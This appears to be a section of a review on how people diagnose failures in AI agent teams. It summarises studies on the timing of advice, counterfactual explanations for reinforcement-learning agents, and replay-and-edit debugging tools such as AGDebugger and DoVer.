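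Whether people see advice before or after making their own judgement may explain some of this variation. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who read witness statements from three mock criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. Participants also received advice that they believed came from an AI system. The advice agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half of the participants saw the advice before giving their own judgement, and the other half saw it afterwards.

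| Own judgement was correct | Advice came first | Judgement came first |
|---|---|---|
| Case with wrong advice | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Both cases with right advice | 63.2% | 35.1% |

People who judged first had seen no advice, so the table compares aided judgements with unaided ones. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points. The benefit of right advice is harder to estimate because participants counted as correct only if they got both cases right. If success in one case was independent of success in the other, the figures correspond to about 80% per case with advice and 59% without, a gain of about 20 points. On these rough numbers, showing advice first does more good than harm only if the advice is right more than about 60% of the time. Opus 5 is well above that level when it names the agent at fault on a long run, but well below it when it names the step.

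However, judging first did not fully protect people. When those participants then saw the wrong advice and could confirm or change it, only 43% ended with the correct answer. Of the people who saw the advice first, 34% responded to it correctly, and the difference between the groups is not statistically reliable. Few people in either group accepted the wrong advice outright (25 of 150). Many of the others apparently moved to "medium", a compromise between the witnesses and the computer. An analyst choosing a step has no such middle option, but could waste time by changing both the suggested step and the one that originally looked wrong.

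In a second experiment, 260 people judged nine cases with clearer evidence. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI wrongly suggested guilt, people who had seen the advice put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for those who had not. The effect was smaller than in the first experiment, but wrong advice still influenced people in cases they could easily have judged alone.

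Agudo and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments in which judging first seemed to help. In one, people estimated whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. They were most accurate when they made an estimate, saw the computer's, and then revised their own. In the other, people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. When the AI was wrong, those who had chosen before seeing its advice did better and followed that advice less often, though it still influenced them somewhat.

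The analyst could similarly mark a suspect step and write a short reason before seeing the program's choice. The interface could then show both answers and ask the analyst to check each, for example by opening the page, instead of offering a button that replaces the analyst's answer with the program's. This would take longer. It seems most worthwhile for finding steps in long runs, and may be unnecessary for naming the agent, which the program usually gets right. These recommendations extrapolate from studies using mock trials and meals, where participants could not test the advice. An analyst can test it, which could matter more than whether the analyst answers before or after seeing it.

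Marking a step first might also help people learn to diagnose failures without the program, because they would practise reading the trace instead of going straight to the highlighted line. The experiments on timing measured judgements only while advice was part of the task, and Alaboudi and LaToza did not test developers on new faults after taking the hypotheses away. A direct test would give one group of analysts the suggestions immediately and another group the same suggestions after a first attempt, then ask both groups to diagnose new failures without suggestions.

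## Explanations of why an agent failed and what would have prevented it

An analyst may know that the failure began with the WebSurfer at step 6 but not why it opened the wrong page, or what would have made it open another. An explanation is supposed to answer these questions, often with a counterfactual. Some counterfactuals change the agent's surroundings. For example, the WebSurfer would have found the right prices if the site had shown last year's table first. Others change what the agent did, such as which page the WebSurfer opened. Researchers have tested both kinds on people, with results that seem to conflict. The agents in these experiments learned simple games by reinforcement learning, so applying the results to teams of language models is an extrapolation.

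### The scene that the agent needed

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) presents explanations for people who cannot retrain an agent but can change its surroundings. For example, someone who learns that a warehouse robot skips a pallet because of its colour can use a different pallet.

Their method starts from a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will see next if it takes a given action. Singh and colleagues added a reverse world model, which works backwards from a scene and an action to the scene that came before. They trained it on the agent's own recordings, played in reverse order. An explanation then takes four steps:

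1. The user names the action that the agent should have taken.
2. The ordinary world model predicts the scene that this action would have produced.
3. The reverse model takes that scene and the action, and generates a picture of the scene that should have come before.
4. The user compares this picture with what the agent actually faced. Any difference is a possible cause of the failure.

The reverse model learned from situations in which the agent normally took that action, so the third step does not just return the actual scene. But the method does not check whether the agent would act correctly in the generated scene.

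In the experiment, 70 people watched agents fail to make coffee in a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not work out the answer from common sense. Singh and colleagues had trained each agent in one fixed layout and then moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of each failure, and 37 participants also saw a generated scene beside each snapshot. To name the cause, participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in 16.

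| What had changed | Correct with generated scenes | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| A necessary object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| Something blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| An unnecessary object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| All four failures | 65% | 27% |

The difference is large for every type of failure. People given the generated scenes also reported less mental effort and took about as long as the others, roughly three and a half minutes per failure.

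However, the task suited the method unusually well. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained the agents so narrowly that small changes would make them fail. The reverse model had learned only from the original layout, so the scenes it generated would mostly have shown the kitchen before the change. People who saw these scenes could compare the two layouts, while the others had to guess what the original looked like. A more demanding comparison would give the second group an ordinary picture of the original kitchen. If that helped them as much, the reverse model would be useful mainly when nobody knows which earlier situation to compare with the failure.

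Even with the pictures, only 10 of 37 people realised that the absence of an object the recipe didn't need had confused the agent. The others may not have looked for the cause in something so irrelevant. The analyst could have the same difficulty if the WebSurfer chose the wrong link because an advertisement had disappeared from the page.

The group with explanations also reported more trust in the agent, although they had just watched it fail four times. Their higher trust does not seem to reflect better judgement.

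### The actions that would have prevented a crash

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, argue that knowing an agent would have avoided a failure in different surroundings often doesn't help someone prevent that failure. A self-driving car might have avoided a crash if it had been in the left lane, but knowing this doesn't help if another car was blocking that lane. Their method instead searches for actions the agent could have taken to prevent the failure.

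In their driving game, the car can change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. ACTER takes the five actions before a crash and makes slightly altered copies of the sequence. It tries each copy in a simulator, with the other cars behaving as they did before, and keeps the most promising ones. It then combines and alters these to make new sequences, and repeats the process for five generations. Gajcin and Dusparic use five criteria for a good counterfactual:

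- **Validity:** the new actions prevent the failure if everything outside the agent's control stays the same.
- **Proximity:** the new actions are close to the original ones. For example, a small reduction in speed is better than a large one.
- **Sparsity:** few actions change.
- **Stochastic uncertainty:** the new actions would probably also prevent the failure under other conditions, such as different behaviour by other drivers. Despite the name, a higher score is better.
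- **Recency:** the changes come shortly before the failure.

ACTER requires validity and looks for good compromises among the other criteria. It may offer several alternatives, such as one that changes a single action and another that changes two but is more likely to work in different traffic. In the driving game, proximity and sparsity both depend only on how many of the five actions change, so proximity adds no further information.

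In a driving game, ACTER found alternative actions that would have prevented 89% of 247 crashes. These actions scored 0.85 out of 1 for preventing the crash in other traffic conditions. In a second game, where the agent had to grow a tomato plant, ACTER found alternative actions for every failure, but they scored zero for preventing the failure in other weather conditions. Actions that would have prevented a failure in one run may therefore be poor advice for the next.

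The preference for recent changes is a problem when failures develop slowly. Gajcin and Dusparic included it because people tend to imagine undoing recent events, and because it is rarely useful to hear that a car would not have crashed if it had never entered the street. The cost of a counterfactual on this criterion is

R = Σ 2i / [k(k + 1)],

where k is the number of actions that ACTER considers, i counts backwards from the failure, and the sum covers the actions that change. (The published formula omits the i, but the published scores make sense only with it.) When k is 5, changing the last action costs 1/15 and changing the first costs 5/15.

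In the analyst's 40-step run, a search of the last five steps would miss the WebSurfer's mistake at step 6. A search of all 40 would find it, but would penalize correcting it 35 times as heavily as changing the Orchestrator's final report at step 40. The counterfactual with the lowest penalty would be that the report would have been right if the Orchestrator had written a different number, which is true but doesn't help the analyst. A search for the decisive error would rank the earliest correction first. A tool for long runs could drop the recency criterion, or show the best early correction beside the best late one.

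### Did people learn to diagnose crashes?

Gajcin and Dusparic tested their explanations on 60 people. Each person first studied ten crashes with explanations. One group saw full counterfactuals, which gave the action to change and what the car should have done instead. The other saw only which action to change. Everyone then diagnosed nine new crashes without explanations.

| | Full counterfactual | Action at fault only |
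|---|---|---|
| Named the action to change | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Said how to prevent the crash | 17.0% | 18.5% |

If each group had 30 people, the first row represents 115 and 114 correct answers out of 270. The full counterfactuals made no detectable difference to what people could do afterwards, but people rated them as more useful, detailed and actionable. They also said the explanations made them more confident that they understood the car's behaviour (p = .034).

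Gajcin and Dusparic call this a worrying sign of false confidence. They say that Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, found something similar for AI systems that make single decisions. People in that study also saw decisions with explanations first and then predicted new ones without them. But the evidence from the driving game is weak, because Gajcin and Dusparic compared the groups on eight ratings and none of the differences would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

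These results may seem to contradict those of Singh and colleagues, but the two experiments measured different things.

| | Reverse world model | ACTER |
|---|---|---|
| What the explanation showed | The surroundings the agent needed | The action the agent should have taken |
| Comparison group | No explanation | A shorter explanation |
| During the test | Explanation on screen | No explanation |
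| Result measured | Aided performance | Transfer |
| Named the cause correctly | 65% against 27% | 42.6% against 42.2% |

Singh and colleagues found that people diagnose failures better when they can see an explanation. They did not test the same people on new failures without the generated scenes, so their study doesn't show whether the benefit lasts. Gajcin and Dusparic did test people without explanations, but had no comparison group that had never seen any. The equal scores for their two kinds of explanation could therefore mean that both taught people a great deal or that neither taught them anything.

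The scores for naming the action are also a poor test of the full counterfactual, because the ten examples had shown both groups which action to change. The second row of the results is more relevant, because the extra information was about what the car should have done instead, but it shows no benefit either. If people chose that answer from the car's five possible actions, guessing would be right about 20% of the time, at least as often as either group was.

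An older study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), included the group that ACTER's study lacked. Madumal, Miller and colleagues explained the actions of an agent that played the strategy game StarCraft II. They drew a causal graph by hand, with arrows showing, for example, that building barracks leads to more army units, which destroy enemy buildings. Software estimated the strength of each connection while the agent trained.

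The program explains why the agent took an action by giving the action's immediate effect and the goal it serves, leaving out the steps between. It answers questions such as "Why not build barracks?" by simulating the other action and reporting what differs. The answer might be that the agent needs more supply depots first so it can destroy more enemy units and buildings.

Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people among four conditions. Participants watched five clips of the game, with or without explanations, then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. They earned two points for a correct prediction and one for answering "I don't know".

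| Explanation during the first five clips | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal explanation | 10.90 |
| More detailed causal explanation | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action was likely to affect | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal explanations helped people predict what the agent would do in clips that had no explanation. People who had seen these explanations made only about one more correct prediction in eight than people who had seen none, but the difference was statistically reliable (p = .006). The more detailed explanations did not reliably improve predictions compared with no explanations, and neither version reliably changed how much people trusted the agent.

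This is evidence of transfer, and suggests that ACTER's explanations might also have looked useful if they had been compared with no explanation. But someone who can predict an agent's next move may still be unable to diagnose a failure. They could learn that the agent always builds supply depots first without being able to say which decision lost the battle. The method also needs someone to draw a causal graph. Madumal and colleagues' graph had nine variables, and a graph for a team that browses the web and writes code would need many more.

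### Helpful explanations and popular ones

Other studies from before 2025 show that similar explanations can have very different effects. The agents in these studies are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparisons between explanations are still useful because researchers have seldom repeated them.

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained two agents to play Space Invaders. One agent could not see its own ship, but it scored about as well as the other, and people could not reliably identify it by watching the two play.

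The explanations were pictures of the game altered just enough to make the agent choose a different action. One neural network compressed the original picture while removing clues about the agent's choice. A second network rebuilt the picture from this compressed version and a different action, so the new picture had to differ in whatever mattered to the agent's choice. In pictures made for the flawed agent, the ship never moved, because its position didn't affect what the agent did.

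Thirty people studied ten such pictures for each agent. Before seeing them, 57% correctly picked out the flawed agent, and nobody identified the flaw. Afterwards, 90% picked out the flawed agent, and 60% also identified the flaw.

Another 30 people saw real images from earlier games instead of generated ones. For each situation, a program found the most similar one in which the agent had acted differently. These images often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways. The share of people who picked the right agent fell from 63% to 47%. This fall could be due to chance, but the real images clearly did not help as much as the generated ones.

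If a failed run is shown beside a successful one that also used a different website, plan and order of steps, the analyst may pick the wrong difference as the cause of the failure.

Olson and colleagues used a special setting for the flawed agent to make the changes in its pictures easier to see, which may have exaggerated the benefit. Participants could not return to the pictures when they gave their final answers, but they were still judging the same two agents, so the study did not test whether the benefit would carry over to a new flaw.

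People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations work. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) tested how well people could identify the priorities of three simulated drivers, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. One group saw videos of what would have happened if the car had taken its second-best action, another saw bar charts of the expected reward from each of the car's goals, and a third saw both. A fourth group saw only clips of the driving. In the first of two experiments, with 115 people, the average share of correct answers was 42% with the videos, 45% with the charts, 64% with both and 31% with only the clips. The group that saw only the clips gave the highest average satisfaction rating, though it was not reliably higher than the others.

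In the second experiment, 49 people tried all three kinds of explanation. They again did best with the combination, but 26 ranked it last, and one called it "too confusing". A company that chose between these displays by asking its analysts which they liked could easily pick one that helps them less.

### Explaining several agents at once

An agent in a team may fail to act because a teammate did not do its part. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) developed an early way to explain this in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In one example, rescuing a victim requires both a flying robot and a ground robot. An explanation that covers only the flying robot's situation could miss that no ground robot was there to help. Boggess and colleagues therefore gave their program rules about which robots each task requires. The program used these rules to answer questions about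 when robots do a task, why they don't, and what they do in a given situation.

That method assumed a single controller that sees everything. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) extended the approach to robots that act separately and see only their immediate surroundings. Because these robots share no clock, it may be impossible to tell whether one finished its task before or after another.

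The program runs the team many times and records the order in which each robot finished its own tasks. It merges the records of each run into a diagram, where an arrow means that one task came before another. Tasks on separate branches have no known order. When someone asks why two robots don't do task C after task A, the program looks for the smallest set of conditions that separates that situation from those in which the robots did C. If task B came before C in the diagrams, the answer is that B must come first. If their order is unknown, the answer is that B "may" need to come first.

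In a study of 21 people, participants predicted the robots' behaviour better with these explanations than with ones that the program built for each robot separately and then combined. In another study, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with summaries based on the diagrams, and 3.1 with a separate flowchart for each robot. Both studies measured how well people performed while they had these aids. The separately built explanations left out uncertain conditions, so missing information may account for some of their disadvantage.

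The word "must" is stronger than the evidence supports, because tasks that always happen in the same order don't necessarily depend on one another. "May" is more accurate, but in a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the program's explanations contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones, which would hardly help an operator decide what to change.

These explanations also describe how a team generally behaves, so they cannot by themselves identify the cause of one failed run. The analyst might learn that the Coder normally checks dates only when the Orchestrator tells it to. That is a useful clue, but the analyst would still need the trace to see whether the Orchestrator told it to in the failed run.

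### When a causal diagram makes decisions worse

A correct explanation can make people's decisions worse. In *How causal information affects decisions* (2020), Zheng, Marsh and colleagues asked people to choose the best advice for someone in an everyday situation, and showed some of them a simple diagram or short text about the relevant causes. The experiments did not involve AI agents. The table shows how many people chose the best answer.

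| Decision | Participants | No causal information | With causal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding weight gain | General public | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Managing diabetes | People without diabetes | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Managing diabetes | People with type 2 diabetes | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| Reducing the risk to retirement savings | General public | 70.3% | 58.0% |

The first three rows compare seeing a diagram with receiving no causal information, and the last row combines diagrams and text. The result for people with diabetes comes from only 23 participants and could be due to chance. The other differences are statistically reliable, and the first two appeared again when Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiments with new participants.

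Zheng and colleagues suggest that people struggle to combine a diagram with their existing beliefs about a familiar subject, while people new to the subject can simply accept the diagram. This fits the results for the weight and diabetes questions but not the savings question, where the information seemed to worsen people's answers whether or not they had investing experience. *Causal information changes how we reason* (Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism as still unknown.

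Part of the problem may be that the diagrams showed only whether each cause raised or lowered the outcome, not by how much. On the weight question, the diagram increased the share of people who recommended a half-hour walk every weekend from 9% to about 15%. Exercise affects weight, but a short weekly walk will do less than a healthy diet. Similarly, a diagram that connects five agents to a failed report could lead the analyst to correct an agent that contributed little to the failure, unless it also shows how much each correction would help.

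Confidence rose and fell with accuracy in these experiments. When Zheng and colleagues repeated them, the diagram reduced the share of people who were very confident about the weight question from 83% to 70%. Among people without diabetes who answered the diabetes question, it raised the share who were very confident from 42% to 69%. Explaining causes therefore does not always create false confidence. However, these people answered a question with the diagram in front of them, while ACTER's participants rated their understanding after explanations that may have taught them little.

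A new analyst could well benefit from a diagram of how the agents depend on one another. A developer who has run the same team of agents for months might do better to write down a diagnosis before looking at the diagram. No study has tested whether experienced and inexperienced users of agent teams differ in this way.

### Judging an explanation by the repair

The studies above test whether explanations help people name a cause, predict an action or answer questions. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, argue that evaluations should instead test whether an explanation helps someone repair the agent. They propose a benchmark, EvalXRL, but have not yet published results from it.

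The researchers would first break an agent in a known way. They might make it care too little about future rewards, or make a temperature sensor in a simulated data centre read 5°C too high. A language model acting as a programmer would then try to repair the agent with the help of one explanation method, which it could use as often as it liked within a fixed budget. The score is the proportion of the lost performance that the repair restores:

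repair score = (repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken).

Suppose a healthy agent earns 100 points, a broken one earns 20, and a programmer uses an explanation to repair the broken agent to 80. The repair recovers 60 of the 80 lost points, so it scores 0.75. If the same programmer can bring the agent back to 60 points without the explanation, that attempt scores 0.5, and the explanation gets credit only for the extra 0.25. Another programmer would receive a plain description of the fault, and their score would give a rough upper limit on how much any explanation could help. Even knowing the fault, that programmer might not be able to repair the agent fully.

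The comparison with no explanation, which ACTER's study lacked, can also show whether an explanation does harm. Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault, probably by drawing attention to a real symptom that did not cause the failure. Their main score cannot fall below zero, so they plan to test this prediction with an uncapped version.

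EvalXRL would avoid rewarding explanations just because people like them, but it would not show directly whether they help people. A language model may use a long table well that an analyst would find unreadable, or misread a picture that the analyst would understand. Rachum and colleagues suggest comparing the model's verdicts with those of about 12 people with programming experience. They also acknowledge that a method could raise the repair score by letting the programmer fix the fault without understanding it.

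## Asking questions of a failed run and replaying it with changes

An explanation prepared in advance may not answer the analyst's question. The analyst may want to know why the report gives an increase of 12%, or whether that figure would have been right if the Orchestrator had named the year in its instruction to the WebSurfer. Since 2004, programmers have had a tool that traces an output back to its causes. Newer tools for teams of agents let people change one step of a failed run and rerun the rest.

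### Tracing an output back to its causes

Ko and Myers report in *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* that developers' first guesses about the cause of a fault were wrong almost 90% of the time. Most debugging tools depend on such guesses, because the developer has to choose which code to examine. Ko and Myers's tool, the Whyline, lets the developer start from something visible on the screen and ask why it did or didn't happen.

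The first version of the Whyline was built for Alice, a system for making animated 3D worlds. *Designing the Whyline* (Ko and Myers) describes a programmer making a Pac-Man game who expected Pac to shrink when the ghost touched him, but he stayed the same size. She chose "Why didn't Pac resize?" from a menu, and the Whyline showed her a diagram of the events that had prevented it. Her code stopped Pac from shrinking once he had eaten the big dot, and he had just eaten it. The code was working as she had written it, so searching it for a mistake would have wasted her time.

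To answer such questions, the Whyline records the program as it runs and follows two kinds of link backwards. A data dependency connects a value to the instructions that produced it. A control dependency connects an instruction to the condition or call that made it run. One example is a painting program whose colour sliders produced the wrong colours. The developer draws a line, closes the program, clicks on the line in the recording and asks why it has that colour. The tool then works backwards:

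1. It finds the instruction that drew the line and the colour value that this instruction used.
2. It follows the value back to the instruction that created the colour.
3. It displays that code, where the developer can see that the amount of blue comes from the green slider.

To answer a "why didn't" question, the tool looks for code that could have produced the missing result, then for what kept that code from running. A condition for running it may not have been met, or nothing may have called it.

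Ko and Myers tested the Alice version with students who had 90 minutes to build a Pac-Man game. Four worked without the Whyline and five with it. In the six cases where the same mistake caused the same failure in both groups, students took an average of 156 seconds to find the cause without the Whyline and 20 seconds with it. The students with the Whyline also completed more of the game's six parts (3.2 on average, against 2.25).

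The size of this benefit is uncertain. The two groups came from separate studies, the comparison covers only the failures that happened to match, and Ko and Myers improved the tool between sessions. The first student used a version that did not yet let him or her ask why something hadn't happened, and quickly decided it was useless.

Ko and Myers's *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* describes a later experiment that gives better evidence. Twenty master's students in software engineering investigated two real faults in ArgoUML, a design program with 150,000 lines of code. Ten used the Whyline. The other ten used the same interface with a conventional debugger, which pauses the program at lines the developer chooses. Everyone had 30 minutes for each fault.

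| Fault | Succeeded with the Whyline | Succeeded with the conventional debugger |
|---|---|---|
| A checkbox that should not be there | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| A class missing from a list | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The Whyline group also dealt with the first fault about twice as fast. The result for the second fault is weaker. Ko and Myers report it as statistically significant, but an exact test, which suits such small groups better, gives p = .09. The students were all new to ArgoUML and could not edit the program to test an idea, so the benefit might differ for developers working on their own code.

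Even those who found the code behind the second fault took a long time to understand what was wrong with it. The Whyline can trace what a program did, but it has no information about what the program should have done.

Some students found that an event they had ruled out had happened, and said they should be more careful about their assumptions. Ko and Myers suggest that the tool could help teach diagnosis, but they did not test anyone on new faults without the tool.

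### What carries over to language-model agents

A tool could trace part of the analyst's failed run in this way. The Coder's calculation is ordinary code, so the tool could follow the 12% back to the two prices that went into it. But a language model wrote those prices into the code, and its input was a long conversation. An exact trace would lead back to every message in that conversation without showing which ones mattered.

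"Why didn't" questions are harder still. The Whyline can find an instruction that never ran, because that instruction is in the program. The WebSurfer's program probably has no instruction for checking the year in a table's heading, so a similar tool would have nothing to find. The analyst could ask the WebSurfer why it didn't check, but the answer would be newly generated text, which may not match what happened.

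Developers can still debug the software around the model in familiar ways. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a debugger for coding agents. It can pause a run before or after each request to the model and each use of a tool, so the developer can read the prompt, edit it and continue. In a study of 12 people, those who used AgentStepper found 60% of the bugs, while those who read raw logs found 17%. The AgentStepper users also reported less frustration (2.4 out of 7, compared with 5.4).

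However, these bugs were in the agent's ordinary program code, where conventional methods should work best. The analyst's problem is more like the second task, in which participants answered questions about what an agent had done during a run. They scored almost the same on that task with AgentStepper (67%) as without it (64%).

### Searching for examples of a behaviour

When nobody can trace an agent's decision exactly, people can still look for a pattern in what it does. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a tool for searching recordings of a game-playing agent. In a driving game, the user chooses a starting situation, an ending situation and a constraint from drop-down menus. For example, the user can search for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and at some point is no longer behind a car. The menus allow 30,000 queries.

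The software turns the query into a logical formula and checks it against descriptions of the recorded frames. It scans forwards to find where a matching clip ends, then backwards to find where it starts. Because it searches only existing recordings, it cannot show what the agent would do in a situation that never arose.

Amitai and colleagues tested whether people could use such searches to find a fault. They made a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. After that, the car tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students watched two examples and suggested what had triggered the change. Eight then tested their ideas with ASQ-IT, while the other five watched clips that a program called HIGHLIGHTS had chosen as important.

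| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before testing, out of 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score, out of 3 | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Found the exact trigger | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |

Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first idea, and four of them improved their score. One student suspected that the trigger was being above another car in lane 2, and checked by searching for clips of the car in that position, then for clips of it above another car in other lanes. The HIGHLIGHTS users could not look for such counterexamples, and several complained that they had no way to rule anything out.

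Thirteen people are too few for a reliable comparison, and the groups did not start equal. The scoring also exaggerates how much the HIGHLIGHTS group declined. Before testing, students could earn two points by listing the right trigger among several, but the final answer had to be a single trigger and could only score three, one or zero. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had two points before testing, so their scores had to change. The students also had their tool throughout, so the study measured how well they did with its help.

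### Rerunning the team from an edited message

A search can reveal when a failure tends to happen, but testing a cause requires changing it. Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, present AGDebugger, which lets people do this with a team such as Magentic-One. It works as follows:

1. Before each new message, the tool saves a checkpoint, a copy of every agent's state. For the WebSurfer, this includes the current page and how far down it has scrolled.
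2. The user edits an earlier message, or leaves it as it is to see what happens on a second try.
3. The tool restores the agents to that checkpoint and forks the run. It keeps the original and starts a new version from the chosen message.
4. An overview shows each version as a column of coloured blocks, one for each message, so that the user can compare what happened after the fork.

The analyst could add the year to the Orchestrator's instruction just before step 6 and check whether the report is correct, without rerunning the first five steps.

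The restored state is only approximate. Epperson and colleagues aim for one that is "good enough", because no tool can restore everything inside a web browser or on a remote website. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. In a human-AI team, the person's memory cannot be reset either. A commander who replays a naval game from minute two remembers how the battle went, so a better result may come from that knowledge and not from the changed advice.

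Epperson and colleagues first asked six people to describe the errors in two failed runs of 71 and 90 messages. Each person had 15 minutes per run and examined one with AGDebugger and the other with a version that lacked resetting and the overview. The descriptions were equally good with both versions, although five of the six people preferred the full tool.

Replay may still help with diagnosis, since participants spent about ten of the 15 minutes reading before they tried any changes and so had little time to learn from a rerun. But the result suggests that people who can replay a run will still have to read the trace first to decide what to change.

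In the second part, eight other people received a list of the known errors in one of the runs and had 30 minutes to steer the team to the right answer. They made 24 edits in total. Fourteen made an instruction more specific, and the rest simplified an instruction or changed the plan. Only two people succeeded, but participants rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5. Many said that it helped them understand the agents, but Epperson and colleagues did not measure their understanding and had no comparison group.

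Both successful participants edited messages near the beginning of the run. One told the agents to write code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table before reading it. Later edits may have had less effect because the agents still had all the earlier messages in their context.

Some edits failed because the agents could not do what they were told. Several participants told the WebSurfer to visit three websites before replying, but it can carry out only one action per instruction. A person could easily conclude from such a failure that the diagnosis was wrong, when the problem was the wording of the edit.

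### Testing suspected causes automatically

DoVer, Ma and colleagues' method that found failures with several possible repairs, automates this cycle of forming a suspicion and testing it. A language model splits the failed run wherever the team made a new plan. For each part, it picks out a suspect step and writes an intervention, either a new instruction from the Orchestrator to another agent or a revised plan. The team then runs three times from the point of the intervention.

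If at least two of the three reruns succeed, DoVer counts the suspected cause as validated. Otherwise, another model checks whether the agents followed the new instruction and whether they got closer to the answer. If they followed it in at least two reruns and made clear progress, the cause is partly validated. If they followed it but made little progress, the cause is refuted. All other results are inconclusive.

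| Tasks | Causes tested | Reruns that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench questions from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA questions from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| Other GAIA questions, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |
| Mathematics problems, with a different team | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

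Many of DoVer's tests were inconclusive, which can happen when an agent is unable to carry out the new instruction. In one case, DoVer told the WebSurfer to jump to the bottom of an article, but the WebSurfer had no tool for this and scrolled down one screen instead. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three of the failures that had been inconclusive. A "refuted" verdict can also be wrong, because the agents may faithfully follow a poor instruction that was based on a correct diagnosis.

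Ma and colleagues also tried two methods in which a model criticises the final answer and either revises it or gives the team another round. Neither repaired any of the 26 failures on the GAIA questions from Who&When. This fits what happened with AGDebugger, whose users succeeded only with early edits.

DoVer would probably help an analyst less than these figures suggest. The model that wrote the interventions had the correct answer to each question, which an analyst with a new question would not have. DoVer also reran each failed GAIA run in the second row about 12 times, and Ma and colleagues do not report how often the same reruns would have succeeded without any change.

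Adding checkpoints to the existing mathematics team took one engineer a few days and about a thousand lines of code. Ma and colleagues built a simple web page where people can make their own interventions, but did not test whether it helps anyone find the causes of failures.

### How many reruns a repair needs

AGDebugger's users were often unsure whether an edit had worked, partly because the agents might have behaved differently anyway. Suppose the analyst's team gets the right answer in 30% of reruns from step 6 with nothing changed, and would get it in 80% with a true fix. After an edit, a right answer in one rerun is 0.8 / 0.3 ≈ 2.7 times as likely if the edit is a true fix as if it does nothing. Three right answers in three independent reruns are (0.8 / 0.3)³ ≈ 19 times as likely.

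The analyst's confidence should also depend on how plausible the edit was beforehand. If it had a one in five chance of being a true fix, one success raises this to 40% and three successes raise it to 83%. One failure favours "no effect" by 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5 to 1, so two successes and a failure favour the fix by only about 2 to 1.

The same numbers show how easily a useless edit can pass various tests:

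| Test | Useless edit passes | True fix passes |
|---|---|---|
| One rerun succeeds | 30% | 80% |
| At least one of three succeeds | 66% | 99% |
| At least two of three succeed | 22% | 90% |
| All three succeed | 3% | 51% |
| At least six of ten succeed | 5% | 97% |

Bonagiri and colleagues accept one success among the alternative versions of a step, which is lenient when the outcome depends heavily on chance. DoVer's rule of two in three is stricter, but a useless edit would still pass more than a fifth of the time in this example. Requiring all three reruns to succeed excludes almost all useless edits but also rejects about half of the true fixes. Ten reruns separate true fixes from useless edits much better.

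Trying many edits makes the problem worse. An analyst who makes five useless edits and reruns the team once after each has an 83% chance of seeing at least one success. The last edit before the success will look like the fix, and the analyst may misidentify the cause of the failure.

All of this depends on how often the unchanged team succeeds, which can vary widely. If it succeeded in only 7% of reruns, a useless edit would pass DoVer's test about 1% of the time, and luck would explain few of the validated causes. The analyst therefore also needs to rerun the unchanged team from the same checkpoint. The reruns must be independent. If they all reuse one saved page of search results, three successes are weaker evidence than 19 to 1.

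Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build this comparison into a test of how well language models diagnose failures. The agents in their test do office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds. After a failure, a model reads the whole trace, chooses one step and replaces the action there. The agent then continues five times from the new action and five times from its original one. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

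repair effect = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

In the analyst's example, a true fix would score 80% − 30% = 50 percentage points, and a useless edit would score about zero.

Canale and Soulis began with 78 failures that had recurred in at least two of three fresh attempts at the task. They dropped 16 of these because the agent succeeded in at least two of five reruns with nothing changed, so even a failure that looks systematic may disappear without a fix. For the remaining 62, unchanged reruns succeeded only 3.5% of the time. The best of 13 models had an average repair effect of 51 points, though the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably.

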